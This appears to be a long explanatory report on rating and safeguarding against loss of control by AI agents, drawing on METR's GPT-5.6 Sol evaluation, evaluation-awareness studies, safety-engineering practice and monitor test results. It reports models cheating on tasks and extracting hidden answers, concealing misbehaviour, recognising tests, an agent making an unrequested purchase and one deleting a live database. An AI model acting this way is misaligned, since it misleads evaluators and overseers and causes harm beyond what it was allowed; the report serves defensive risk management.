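Capability tests are the most established of these. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names validity as a key consideration for such tests, meaning that a test accurately measures the capability it is meant to assess. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, had trouble with validity in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

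METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

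GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
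|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate runs to more than five years of full-time work. The longest tasks in the test take a person only about a day, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations well beyond them. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

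METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. For an organisation worried about loss of control, however, this score hides relevant evidence, because a model that finds and extracts a hidden file has shown an ability that matters a great deal to anyone trying to contain it. Counting the attempt as a success would also be misleading, because stealing the answer to a long task does not show that the model could have done the task. It would be better to report the cheating separately.

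METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The conclusion may well be right, but a company that cites it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures.

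METR believes the cheating rate can also vary with the wording of the instructions. A deployer that gives the same model different instructions might therefore see more or less cheating than METR did.

### Models that recognise tests

A tendency test measures what a model does when it has the opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI laboratory, and testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research. This setting closely resembles the one Carlucci and colleagues analysed, so the results should be relevant to an AI developer, but they would be much less relevant to a company using an AI purchasing agent.

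The model may recognise that it is in a test, however realistic the setting. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by showing each one 746 records, some of tests and some of real use, and asking which were which. The score was the probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

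The exact scores are uncertain. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could greatly understate another's ability. The models' judgements also depended on which model had produced the real-use records, enough to change the ranking. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that they consider this unprompted or act on the answer.

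Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

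Even a clear experimental result can be hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic said the model might behave worse in real use than in tests. But it added that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the model would be just as cautious in real use.

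Test results can make a model look better or worse than it is, so a company cannot correct for the error by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its results. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform, or it may cheat and appear more capable than it is.

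Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not a reliable way to tell whether it has recognised the test either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in their tasks, found such remarks extremely rare but considers it likely that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. Frequent remarks are more informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. "Not assessable" is a legitimate result, and a company's rating form should include it as an option.

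### What records of use can add

Developers have many records of real use, which avoid the problem of artificial tests. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with human review about 30 minutes later. This led to about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity in five months. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week.

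These numbers are hard to turn into a likelihood. A thousand escalations could be many or few, depending on how much work the agents did, and a better monitor would find more problems even if the agents behaved no worse. Both companies acknowledge gaps in their monitoring and ways to evade it. Anthropic also says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. A record of use is much less useful once the company switches to a new model.

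METR drew a more hopeful conclusion from OpenAI's records. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed and told METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. That is some reassurance, but catching clumsy concealment is limited evidence that a company can catch skilled concealment. METR itself says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Settling the question would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a deployer does not have.

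Records of how well the controls work may be more useful than records of misbehaviour. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agent-written code relative to the number of reviewers, and the number and age of exceptions to the permissions. A deployer can collect these figures on its own agents, and a model has less opportunity to distort them by behaving well when it is being observed.

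### Writing down the rating

With evidence this weak, the rating should be a range. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example. It put the time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the phrase "very low alignment risk" for another model, Claude Fable 5. A short phrase like this is easier to remember than a range, but it does not show how wrong the rating might be.

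For the purchasing agent, the range could run from $15,000, if an employee responds in ten minutes, to $1.26 million, if nobody responds overnight. The lower end assumes that the controls work as they did last time. The upper end assumes that the agent does the worst its permissions allow while one of the STPA scenarios keeps the employee from stopping it. The company should separately note how likely it thinks each case is, and say if this is a guess. If both ends of the range would lead to the same decision, more tests would be of little use. If the decisions would differ, the company knows which fact to check, in this case whether anyone reads the alerts at night.

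The assumptions belong next to the range. For this agent, they would include the model version, the account's permissions, the maximum rate of orders and the hours when someone is on duty. METR did something similar when it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, on the grounds that nothing critical to the risk had changed in its affordances, architecture or training incentives. Anyone who later learns that a listed assumption has changed can see that the rating no longer holds.

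Finally, the record should list what would change the rating. The organisation should reassess the system after a new model version, a new permission, a second unauthorised order or a drill in which revoking access takes longer than ten minutes. Given METR's worry about well-behaved models, somebody should also check that the monitoring still works before lowering the rating if reports of misbehaviour fall sharply after an update.

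## How much protection a given risk warrants

The purchasing agent's rating ran from $15,000 to $1.26 million, but a range of losses does not show how strong the safeguards have to be. The company also has to decide how often it could put up with such a loss. Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants face the same decision, in a discipline called functional safety. They estimate how often an accident would happen without the system, settle how often they could tolerate it, and divide the first figure by the second:

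required risk reduction = unmitigated frequency ÷ tolerable frequency

In an invented example, an organisation's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year. Without safeguards, they take one harmful out-of-scope action in every 10,000 tasks, or 10 a year. If the organisation can tolerate one a century, or 0.01 a year, its safeguards have to reduce the frequency by a factor of 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000.

No single safeguard has to be that strong. Suppose there are three layers (a permission check, an automated monitor and a human reviewer) and each misses 10% of the harmful actions that reach it. If the permission check lets through one harmful action a year, the monitor lets through 0.1 a year and the reviewer 0.01, which is the target.

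Both the unmitigated frequency and the tolerable frequency can be wrong. The unmitigated frequency depends on weak measurements of the model's behaviour. If the true rate is one harmful action in 1,000 tasks, the organisation needs to reduce it by a factor of 10,000, which requires a fourth layer of protection. The tolerable frequency is a choice, so measurement can't settle it. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009), a guide from an industry group named after the main functional-safety standard, assigns the task of defining tolerable risk to the organisation's management.

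The choice should also depend on the harm. The company might accept an unwanted laptop order every month, since staff can cancel it, but accept losing its entire cash balance only once in a thousand years. It should therefore do the division separately for each kind of harm.

### When one fault defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the miss rates works only if the layers fail independently. If the monitor and the reviewer both rely on the agent's own log, both will miss any action the agent leaves out of it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

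Suppose 5% of the harmful actions that the permission check misses in the example are of this kind. The check misses one a year, so 0.05 a year get past all three layers because of the log. The other 0.95 still have to pass two working layers, which let through 0.0095. The total is about 0.06 a year, six times the target, so the organisation would expect one harmful action every 17 years instead of the one a century it had planned for.

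The obvious remedies hardly help:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through each year |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.01 |
| Three layers, with the fault in the log | 0.06 |
| The same, but the monitor and reviewer otherwise miss only 1% | 0.05 |
| A fourth layer that also relies on the log | 0.051 |
| A fourth layer that does not rely on the log | 0.006 |

Better monitoring and more reviewers cannot bring the rate below 0.05, because neither fixes the faulty log. Adding a fourth layer that does not rely on that log, such as a bank-enforced spending limit, brings the rate below the target even if the new layer is no more reliable than the others.

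*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions about risk, lists redundancy, diversity and segregation among nuclear engineers' principles for designing safeguards. Redundancy means having more than one safeguard, diversity means that they work in different ways, and segregation means keeping them apart so that one event cannot disable them all. The extra layer that reads the same log adds redundancy without diversity. HSE puts avoiding the hazard ahead of all three. If the purchasing agent's account cannot place orders, the unmitigated frequency of unwanted orders is close to zero, so little further protection against them is needed.

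Faults that safeguards share are hard to detect. Waiting for incidents takes too long, since an organisation would need about 300 years without a harmful action to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01 a year. Testing each layer separately would not reveal a shared fault, because each would still miss close to 10% of harmful actions. A better test is to plant harmful actions in a copy of the system and count how many get past every layer. Of 1,000 planted actions, about one should get through if the layers are independent and about six if they share the faulty log. The test works only if some of the planted actions are missing from the log, so somebody must already have thought of that fault.

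### As low as reasonably practicable

A target shows when protection is too weak, but an organisation that has met it may still be able to remove more risk at little cost. British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to HSE, the key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave out a measure only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure whose burden only slightly outweighs the risk it averts is still compulsory.

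HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a ratio. An organisation divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and may reject the measure if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk. There is no official formula for the factor, but HSE offers as a rule of thumb the starting point its nuclear inspectors used: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

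Suppose the organisation has added the fourth layer, so that 0.006 harmful actions get through each year, and each would cost the people affected $20 million. A fifth layer that independently catches 90% of the remainder would prevent about $107,000 of harm a year on average. The organisation has already met its target, so the functional-safety formula does not require the fifth layer. Under ALARP, it would have to add the layer at a cost of $200,000 a year, which is 1.9 times the harm prevented. At $500,000 a year, the cost would be 4.7 times the harm prevented, which is grossly disproportionate for a low risk to the public but not for a high one.

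These results are sensitive to the inputs. If each harmful action costs $10 million instead of $20 million, the ratio for the cheaper version rises to 3.7, and the organisation could reject that version on the grounds that the risk is low. HSE expects organisations to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they use the calculation to argue against a measure. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument. The factors come from regulating physical dangers, so applying them to financial damage caused by an AI agent is only an analogy.

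Two details of the British rule are particularly useful to a company deploying agents. First, HSE ignores whether a particular organisation can afford a measure, so a start-up could not justify weaker protection by saying it lacks the money. Second, the organisation must choose the option that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

Most British employers never do these calculations, because they can follow established good practice, which HSE treats as the minimum whatever the estimated risk. There are far fewer established practices for AI agents. The US agencies' voluntary practices could become a baseline, but they are very new. Copying other companies is not a safe substitute, because HSE warns that even a practice used throughout an industry may not reduce risk enough.

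### Where the British limits lie

ALARP applies between an upper limit, above which an activity is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits, and a level so low that the regulator would not usually ask for more. HSE gives figures for these boundaries only where people could die:

| Risk of death | Frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Upper limit of what is tolerable |
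| One member of the public, with the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 a year | Upper limit of what is tolerable |
| One worker or member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Broadly acceptable below this |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | More than 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable |

HSE describes the figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for instance, the annual death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. In practice, the duty to keep reducing risk matters more than the limit.

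The figure for 50 deaths comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames. After improvements, ministers judged the risk there just tolerable, and the criterion is based on that judgement. HSE cautions that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to AI agents would be even harder to justify.

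A company can still copy the structure, with an upper limit, a level below which it stops looking for improvements, and an ALARP duty in between. The two boundaries for the public are a factor of 100 apart. If the organisation in the example used the same ratio, it would set its upper limit at 0.01 harmful actions a year and keep looking for worthwhile improvements until it reached 0.0001.

Other industries use much stricter figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should not occur more than once per billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use limits on a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to justify a given strength of safeguard, because the limits don't refer to any particular harm or its likelihood.

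The gross-disproportion test is being challenged in Britain. In *Quantum v Baker*, a judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes that criticism and a government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation, which recommended in November 2025 replacing the test with one of proportionality that takes several aspects of the level of risk into account. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is taking forward all of the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

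The outcome could matter to a company that adopts the test. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should not exceed benefits, the organisation in the example could reject the $200,000 layer, although the review's wording does not go that far. The company should record the factor it uses so that everyone who approves the safeguards knows how strongly the calculation favours safety.

### Reach and capacity to adapt

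Many companies have no usable estimate of how often their agents would misbehave, but they can still match controls to facts about the system. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) proposes basing controls on how far the effects of the system's decisions spread and whether the system keeps learning once it is in use.

| | Effects stay within one function | Effects spread across functions, regions or industries |
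|---|---|---|
| The model stays fixed | Rules-based controls | Rules-based controls and propagation-risk controls |
| The model learns in use | Rules-based controls and ex-post alignment | All three |

Rules-based controls include tests before launch and limits on what the system may decide. In one example, a bank ran each new lending model on 100 existing client files and had relationship managers compare its recommendations with their own. Ex-post alignment means checking decisions after the system has made them, which becomes more important when nobody can follow its reasoning or when it may have changed since the last test. Propagation-risk controls deal with errors that spread from one system to another, for example by mapping which systems depend on each other and simulating how a failure would spread between them.

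The purchasing agent starts in the top-left cell. If the company connects it to a platform that reorders stock for 500 shops, it moves to the top right, even though the model has not changed. A pricing error that would once have led to one bad order could now reach every shop before anyone noticed. The company can make this judgement before it has recorded any incidents.

The rule is less helpful for deciding how strong each control should be. It specifies that the company should add propagation-risk controls, but not whether they may miss one error in ten or one in a thousand. The distinction between fixed and learning systems is also hard to apply to agents. Lanzolla and colleagues class many generative models as static because the models do not update during use. But an agent built on such a model may keep notes from earlier tasks and act on them later, so its behaviour can change while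 the model stays the same. It would be safer to treat an agent with a lasting memory as a learning system.

A company could use the table to decide which kinds of control it needs and the functional-safety formula to decide how reliable they must be. It could also use each to check the other. For example, if the formula suggests that a wide-reaching agent needs almost no protection, the company has probably counted only the harm inside its own department.

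### Where precaution should set the limit

This arithmetic becomes unreliable when nobody knows the probability of the harm. Suppose one specialist puts the chance of a $1.4 billion loss (the point where Apollo Research's "deviations" end) at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. The expected loss is $1.4 million a year on the first estimate and $140 on the second. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year is a bargain or a waste of money depending on which specialist is right. Averaging the two expected losses gives a precise-looking $700,070, but nearly all of that comes from the first specialist's guess.

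There are no catastrophic cases of AI loss of control to count, so better data cannot settle how much protection the risk warrants, as it normally would. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They also note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. These problems are worst for the most severe risks because, as HSE observes, the greatest uncertainties generally concern events that are less likely but have worse consequences.

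Expected loss is a less reliable guide when harm is irreversible. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can reasonably treat the two as equal, because the good years pay for the bad ones. But if the harm is permanent and large enough, no later good years can make up for it. HSE accepts that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

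For these reasons, a critic can argue that precaution should set the limit. The precautionary principle, as stated at a 1992 United Nations conference, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies the principle more widely, but only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the uncertainty is too great for the usual assessment to continue. The worst forms of loss of control plausibly meet both conditions. An unwanted laptop order meets neither, since the harm is small and the company can work out its size.

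Precaution by itself cannot rank safeguards or show when to stop adding them. If any chance of catastrophe justifies any cost, a $10 million monitoring system and a free change to the agent's permissions are equally required, and so is every further safeguard until the organisation stops using agents altogether. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Short guidance note precautionary principle* explains what that UK committee looks for when policymakers cite the principle. It warns that people without a full understanding of the underlying guidance could use its criteria to support any intervention where there is little evidence of a problem.

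Precautions can also create new risks. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads factories to use a more hazardous one. With agents, a rule that a person must approve every step can lead staff to approve requests without reading them. People could therefore cite precaution to support the rule, if they worry only about the agent's first mistake, or to oppose it, if they worry that staff may stop paying attention. Even the 1992 wording calls for "cost-effective" measures, so applying it requires some way of comparing them.

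The two positions are easier to combine than this suggests. When the probability is unknown, HSE constructs credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, and makes the assumptions needed to assess them. For example, it may assume that exposure to a suspected carcinogen will cause cancer, which puts the chemical under very strict controls. A company could likewise assume that its agent will attempt the most harmful thing its permissions allow, and compare safeguards by how much harm each would still allow.

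An organisation can compare safeguards against a worst-case scenario without estimating how likely that scenario is. Suppose the worst case is that an agent ignores its instructions and deletes all of a company's records. A backup that the agent cannot reach would turn a permanent loss into a few days' delay, while a more carefully worded instruction would do nothing. The backup therefore ranks first.

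The company can also use the scenario to decide when to stop adding precautions. Once everyone affected could recover from the worst credible outcome, it can return to comparing costs and benefits. It seems best to use precaution to limit permanent harm and proportionality to decide how much protection lesser harms warrant. People will still disagree about which scenarios are credible, but they will have something definite to discuss. To treat a scenario as credible, HSE asks for a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm might come about, or a similarity to something already known to be dangerous.

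Some designs can be rejected without estimating how likely they are to fail. HSE would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions a loss of liquid coolant speeds up the nuclear reaction, which then boils away more coolant. An agent with permission to edit its own monitoring software has a similar defect, since a fault in the agent can disable the safeguard that should catch it. Removing that permission is worthwhile even if nobody can estimate how often the agent would misuse it.

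Another approach is robust decision-making, a method from climate and disaster planning. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that performs acceptably across them, so they do not have to agree on which future is most likely. Ziosi and colleagues say that this and similar techniques remain largely untested for advanced AI.

### Who bears the harm

The formula's result depends heavily on the tolerable frequency, and a company that chooses its own figure has a reason to set it too high. Ziosi and colleagues describe a common method called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. The method leaves out harm to others, such as the damage OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

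A company's own losses can be far smaller than the damage it causes. A company worth $50 million that causes $1.4 billion of damage can lose only $50 million, or one twenty-eighth of the total, before it goes bankrupt. If it set the tolerable frequency of such an accident by its own expected losses, its safeguards would be 28 times too weak by the standard of everyone affected. Legal liability and damage to its reputation narrow the gap for smaller accidents, but they cannot make a company lose more than it is worth.

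Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says an organisation must count the risk to other workers and the public as well as to its own employees. The upper limit on tolerable risk is also ten times stricter for the public than for workers. A company could apply the same ratio to its AI agents, accepting a given harm to an uninvolved outsider only a tenth as often as it would accept that harm to itself.

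Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models is riskier than holding it to a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI organisations assess marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a rival's. If each new version may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight versions, although each increase looks small. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed upper limit prevents it because the company compares every version with the same figure.

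A limit that is sensible for one company can be too loose for society. If 1,000 companies each tolerate one serious incident a century, the public should expect ten a year. The incidents might also happen together, because companies that rent the same model share its faults, and one of those faults could defeat safeguards at many companies at once. Lanzolla and colleagues argue that no single firm can see or control risks that spread between connected systems.

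For these reasons, other industries do not let companies set the most serious limits. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The review aimed to correct an overly conservative culture, so taking the decision away from companies does not always make the limit stricter.

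The public may also care about things other than how often a harm occurs. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that offered such activities, although there had been few earlier deaths. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that society expects from people who look after the young. The British figures go back to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", which HSE quotes at the start of its document on nuclear risk.

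Few companies could survey the public before deploying a purchasing agent, and most agents would not require it. But if an agent could seriously harm outsiders, the company can do the division twice, first with the frequency it could tolerate for its own losses and then with the frequency that the people exposed could reasonably accept. It should build its safeguards to meet the stricter result.

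## Which safeguards to use at each level

An organisation can choose its safeguards once it knows how much harm it has to prevent, but the published scales don't help with that choice. Stix and colleagues explicitly leave open which safeguards work against loss of control. They offer a method for reducing what an agent can access, which is sensible to do before buying monitoring tools.

### Context, affordances and permissions

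Stix and colleagues focus on the agent's surroundings because researchers have not agreed which capabilities would make a loss of control possible, or at what point. An organisation can decide which accounts to give an agent without settling that question.

The method begins with the deployment context, which is the task and its environment. An AI system that transcribes an army's old documents poses a different risk from one that helps that army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and the setting is so complex or fast-moving that one failure could set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. The organisation should ask whether its own context is high-stakes, whether giving the agent a particular account or permission would make it so, and how a failure might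 spread to connected systems. It should also ask whether to deploy the agent at all. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The organisation then reviews each proposed affordance. It asks whether the task needs it, what the agent could do with it, including things nobody intends, and whether the agent could persuade a poorly informed employee to grant more. It asks the same questions about each permission, and also how much oversight people give up by granting it. For example, an agent that may run any code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge.

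Stix and colleagues consider an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The proposed assistant would have access to the email system, the user's calendar and files, and the internet, with permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. They would immediately remove internet access, which it doesn't need to answer emails, and permission to delete, since archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. They suggest narrowing most of the rest. The assistant could have access to a single folder, a calendar that shows only which hours are busy, and only the email thread it is answering.

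Restricting the assistant to a single thread would make it worse at its job, because it could not look up what the user promised last month. Stix and colleagues accept that their method reduces usefulness, and they expect commercial pressure to loosen the restrictions. They also think more advanced systems might persuade people to lift the restrictions or find ways round them, so they recommend the method for now and the near future. Their worked example does not cover outsiders hijacking the assistant, for example through hostile instructions in an email, so a company should also ask what a hijacker could do with each permission.

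Permission to place orders fails the first question because the purchasing agent doesn't need it to compare prices. Stix and colleagues cite a real case much like the laptop order, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before taking irreversible actions such as purchases. An account with no means of payment would have made the purchase impossible, whereas the training only made it less likely.

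### Least privilege

This method applies what security engineers call least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. It limits the damage even if nobody notices that the agent has misunderstood its instructions, been hijacked or pursued a goal of its own.

It does depend on somebody knowing what the task requires, which is often unclear at the start. It usually fails gradually, as when an agent gets stuck because it cannot open one folder and a hurried employee gives it the whole drive. Data from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that this is common. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written a rule letting some commands skip approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to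 allow almost anything.

Least privilege can also fail when agents work together, because an agent without a permission can ask one that has it. Security engineers call this failure a confused deputy. Language models are prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent pass on only part of its own authority when it delegates, and that the system check authorisation again at every privileged action.

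The main drawbacks of these safeguards are that they take staff time and interrupt work. If an agent's permissions expire when its task ends, access granted for a rushed fix doesn't become permanent, but the agent has to request access again next time.

### Isolation from live systems

An isolated agent works in a sandbox or on a copy of the organisation's data, so its mistakes don't reach customers or live databases. If the coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 had been isolated, it would have deleted only a copy.

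Isolation works only if the boundary is complete. A copied database gives little protection if it contains working passwords for the original, or if someone opened a connection for convenience and forgot to close it. The break-in at Hugging Face started in a test, so staff should not assume that a test environment is sealed. Before the agent starts, they should check from inside the sandbox which outside systems are reachable, and repeat the check after every change to the network.

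The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox eventually. Code with a hidden flaw is harmless in the sandbox but becomes dangerous once someone adds it to the live product. Isolation gives people time to review the code before that happens, but they still have to review it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because engineers must configure each new capability. Some jobs, such as restarting a failed server, can't be done in isolation. For those, the agent can prepare the change on a copy, and a person or an automated test can release it. The extra step hardly matters for a monthly report, but during an outage the delay could harm the company more than the agent's mistake would have.

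### Logging and monitoring

Staff need logs to investigate an incident or work out what to undo, though logs don't prevent harm by themselves. Reid and colleagues class logging as a foundational control, meaning that other controls depend on it. They recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, because copies that share an account are indistinguishable in the log. The log should also be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

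Even with a complete log, investigators may not be able to tell who or what was at fault. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which harm results from many actions by several agents, where each action is reasonable on its own. They advise assigning responsibility to named people beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake.

Monitoring can prevent harm if someone or something reads the records in time. The fastest version checks each action before it happens. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier examines proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Published tests of this classifier disagree widely:

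| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands, tested by Anthropic | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 12% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, afterwards | 7% |
| Ambiguous tasks, tested by university researchers on an earlier version | 81% |

The last figure comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account of work at HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich, so it deserves some caution. Part of the gap may reflect improvements to the classifier, but the tests also differed in difficulty. A command to wipe a whole database is almost always suspicious, whereas deleting one file too many doesn't look obviously wrong when the agent was told to "clean up old files". A company that gives its agents vague instructions should expect results nearer the bottom of the table.

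The same university test found that the classifier blocked 19.8% of harmless actions. If an agent took 10,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful, the classifier would block about 1,980 harmless ones at that rate. At two minutes each, checking them would take 66 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs. Ordinary work probably produces fewer false alarms than a test designed to be difficult. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, though Anthropic doesn't report how many of the blocks were mistaken.

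An AI monitor can share the blind spots of the agent it watches. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a different model as the monitor therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. It's better if the monitor also has different evidence, such as the bank's record of payments instead of the agent's account of them.

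### Human approval of irreversible actions

Many organisations would rely on a person to approve any action the agent cannot undo. That person may have information that no monitor has, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. The safeguard depends on the person having the time, knowledge and inclination to refuse.

Anthropic's data suggest that people often approve by reflex. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less vigilant during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after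 50 or more requests.

Using people as well as the classifier would have helped very little in this experiment. A second safeguard would have been most valuable for the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

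Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since customers get more out of an agent that interrupts them less. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic's data from real use support the result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

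Even so, the experiment is a strong reason not to ask for approval of every step. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is consistent with its findings if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention. People also seem to examine overall plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wanted something different, but it does suggest that they read it.

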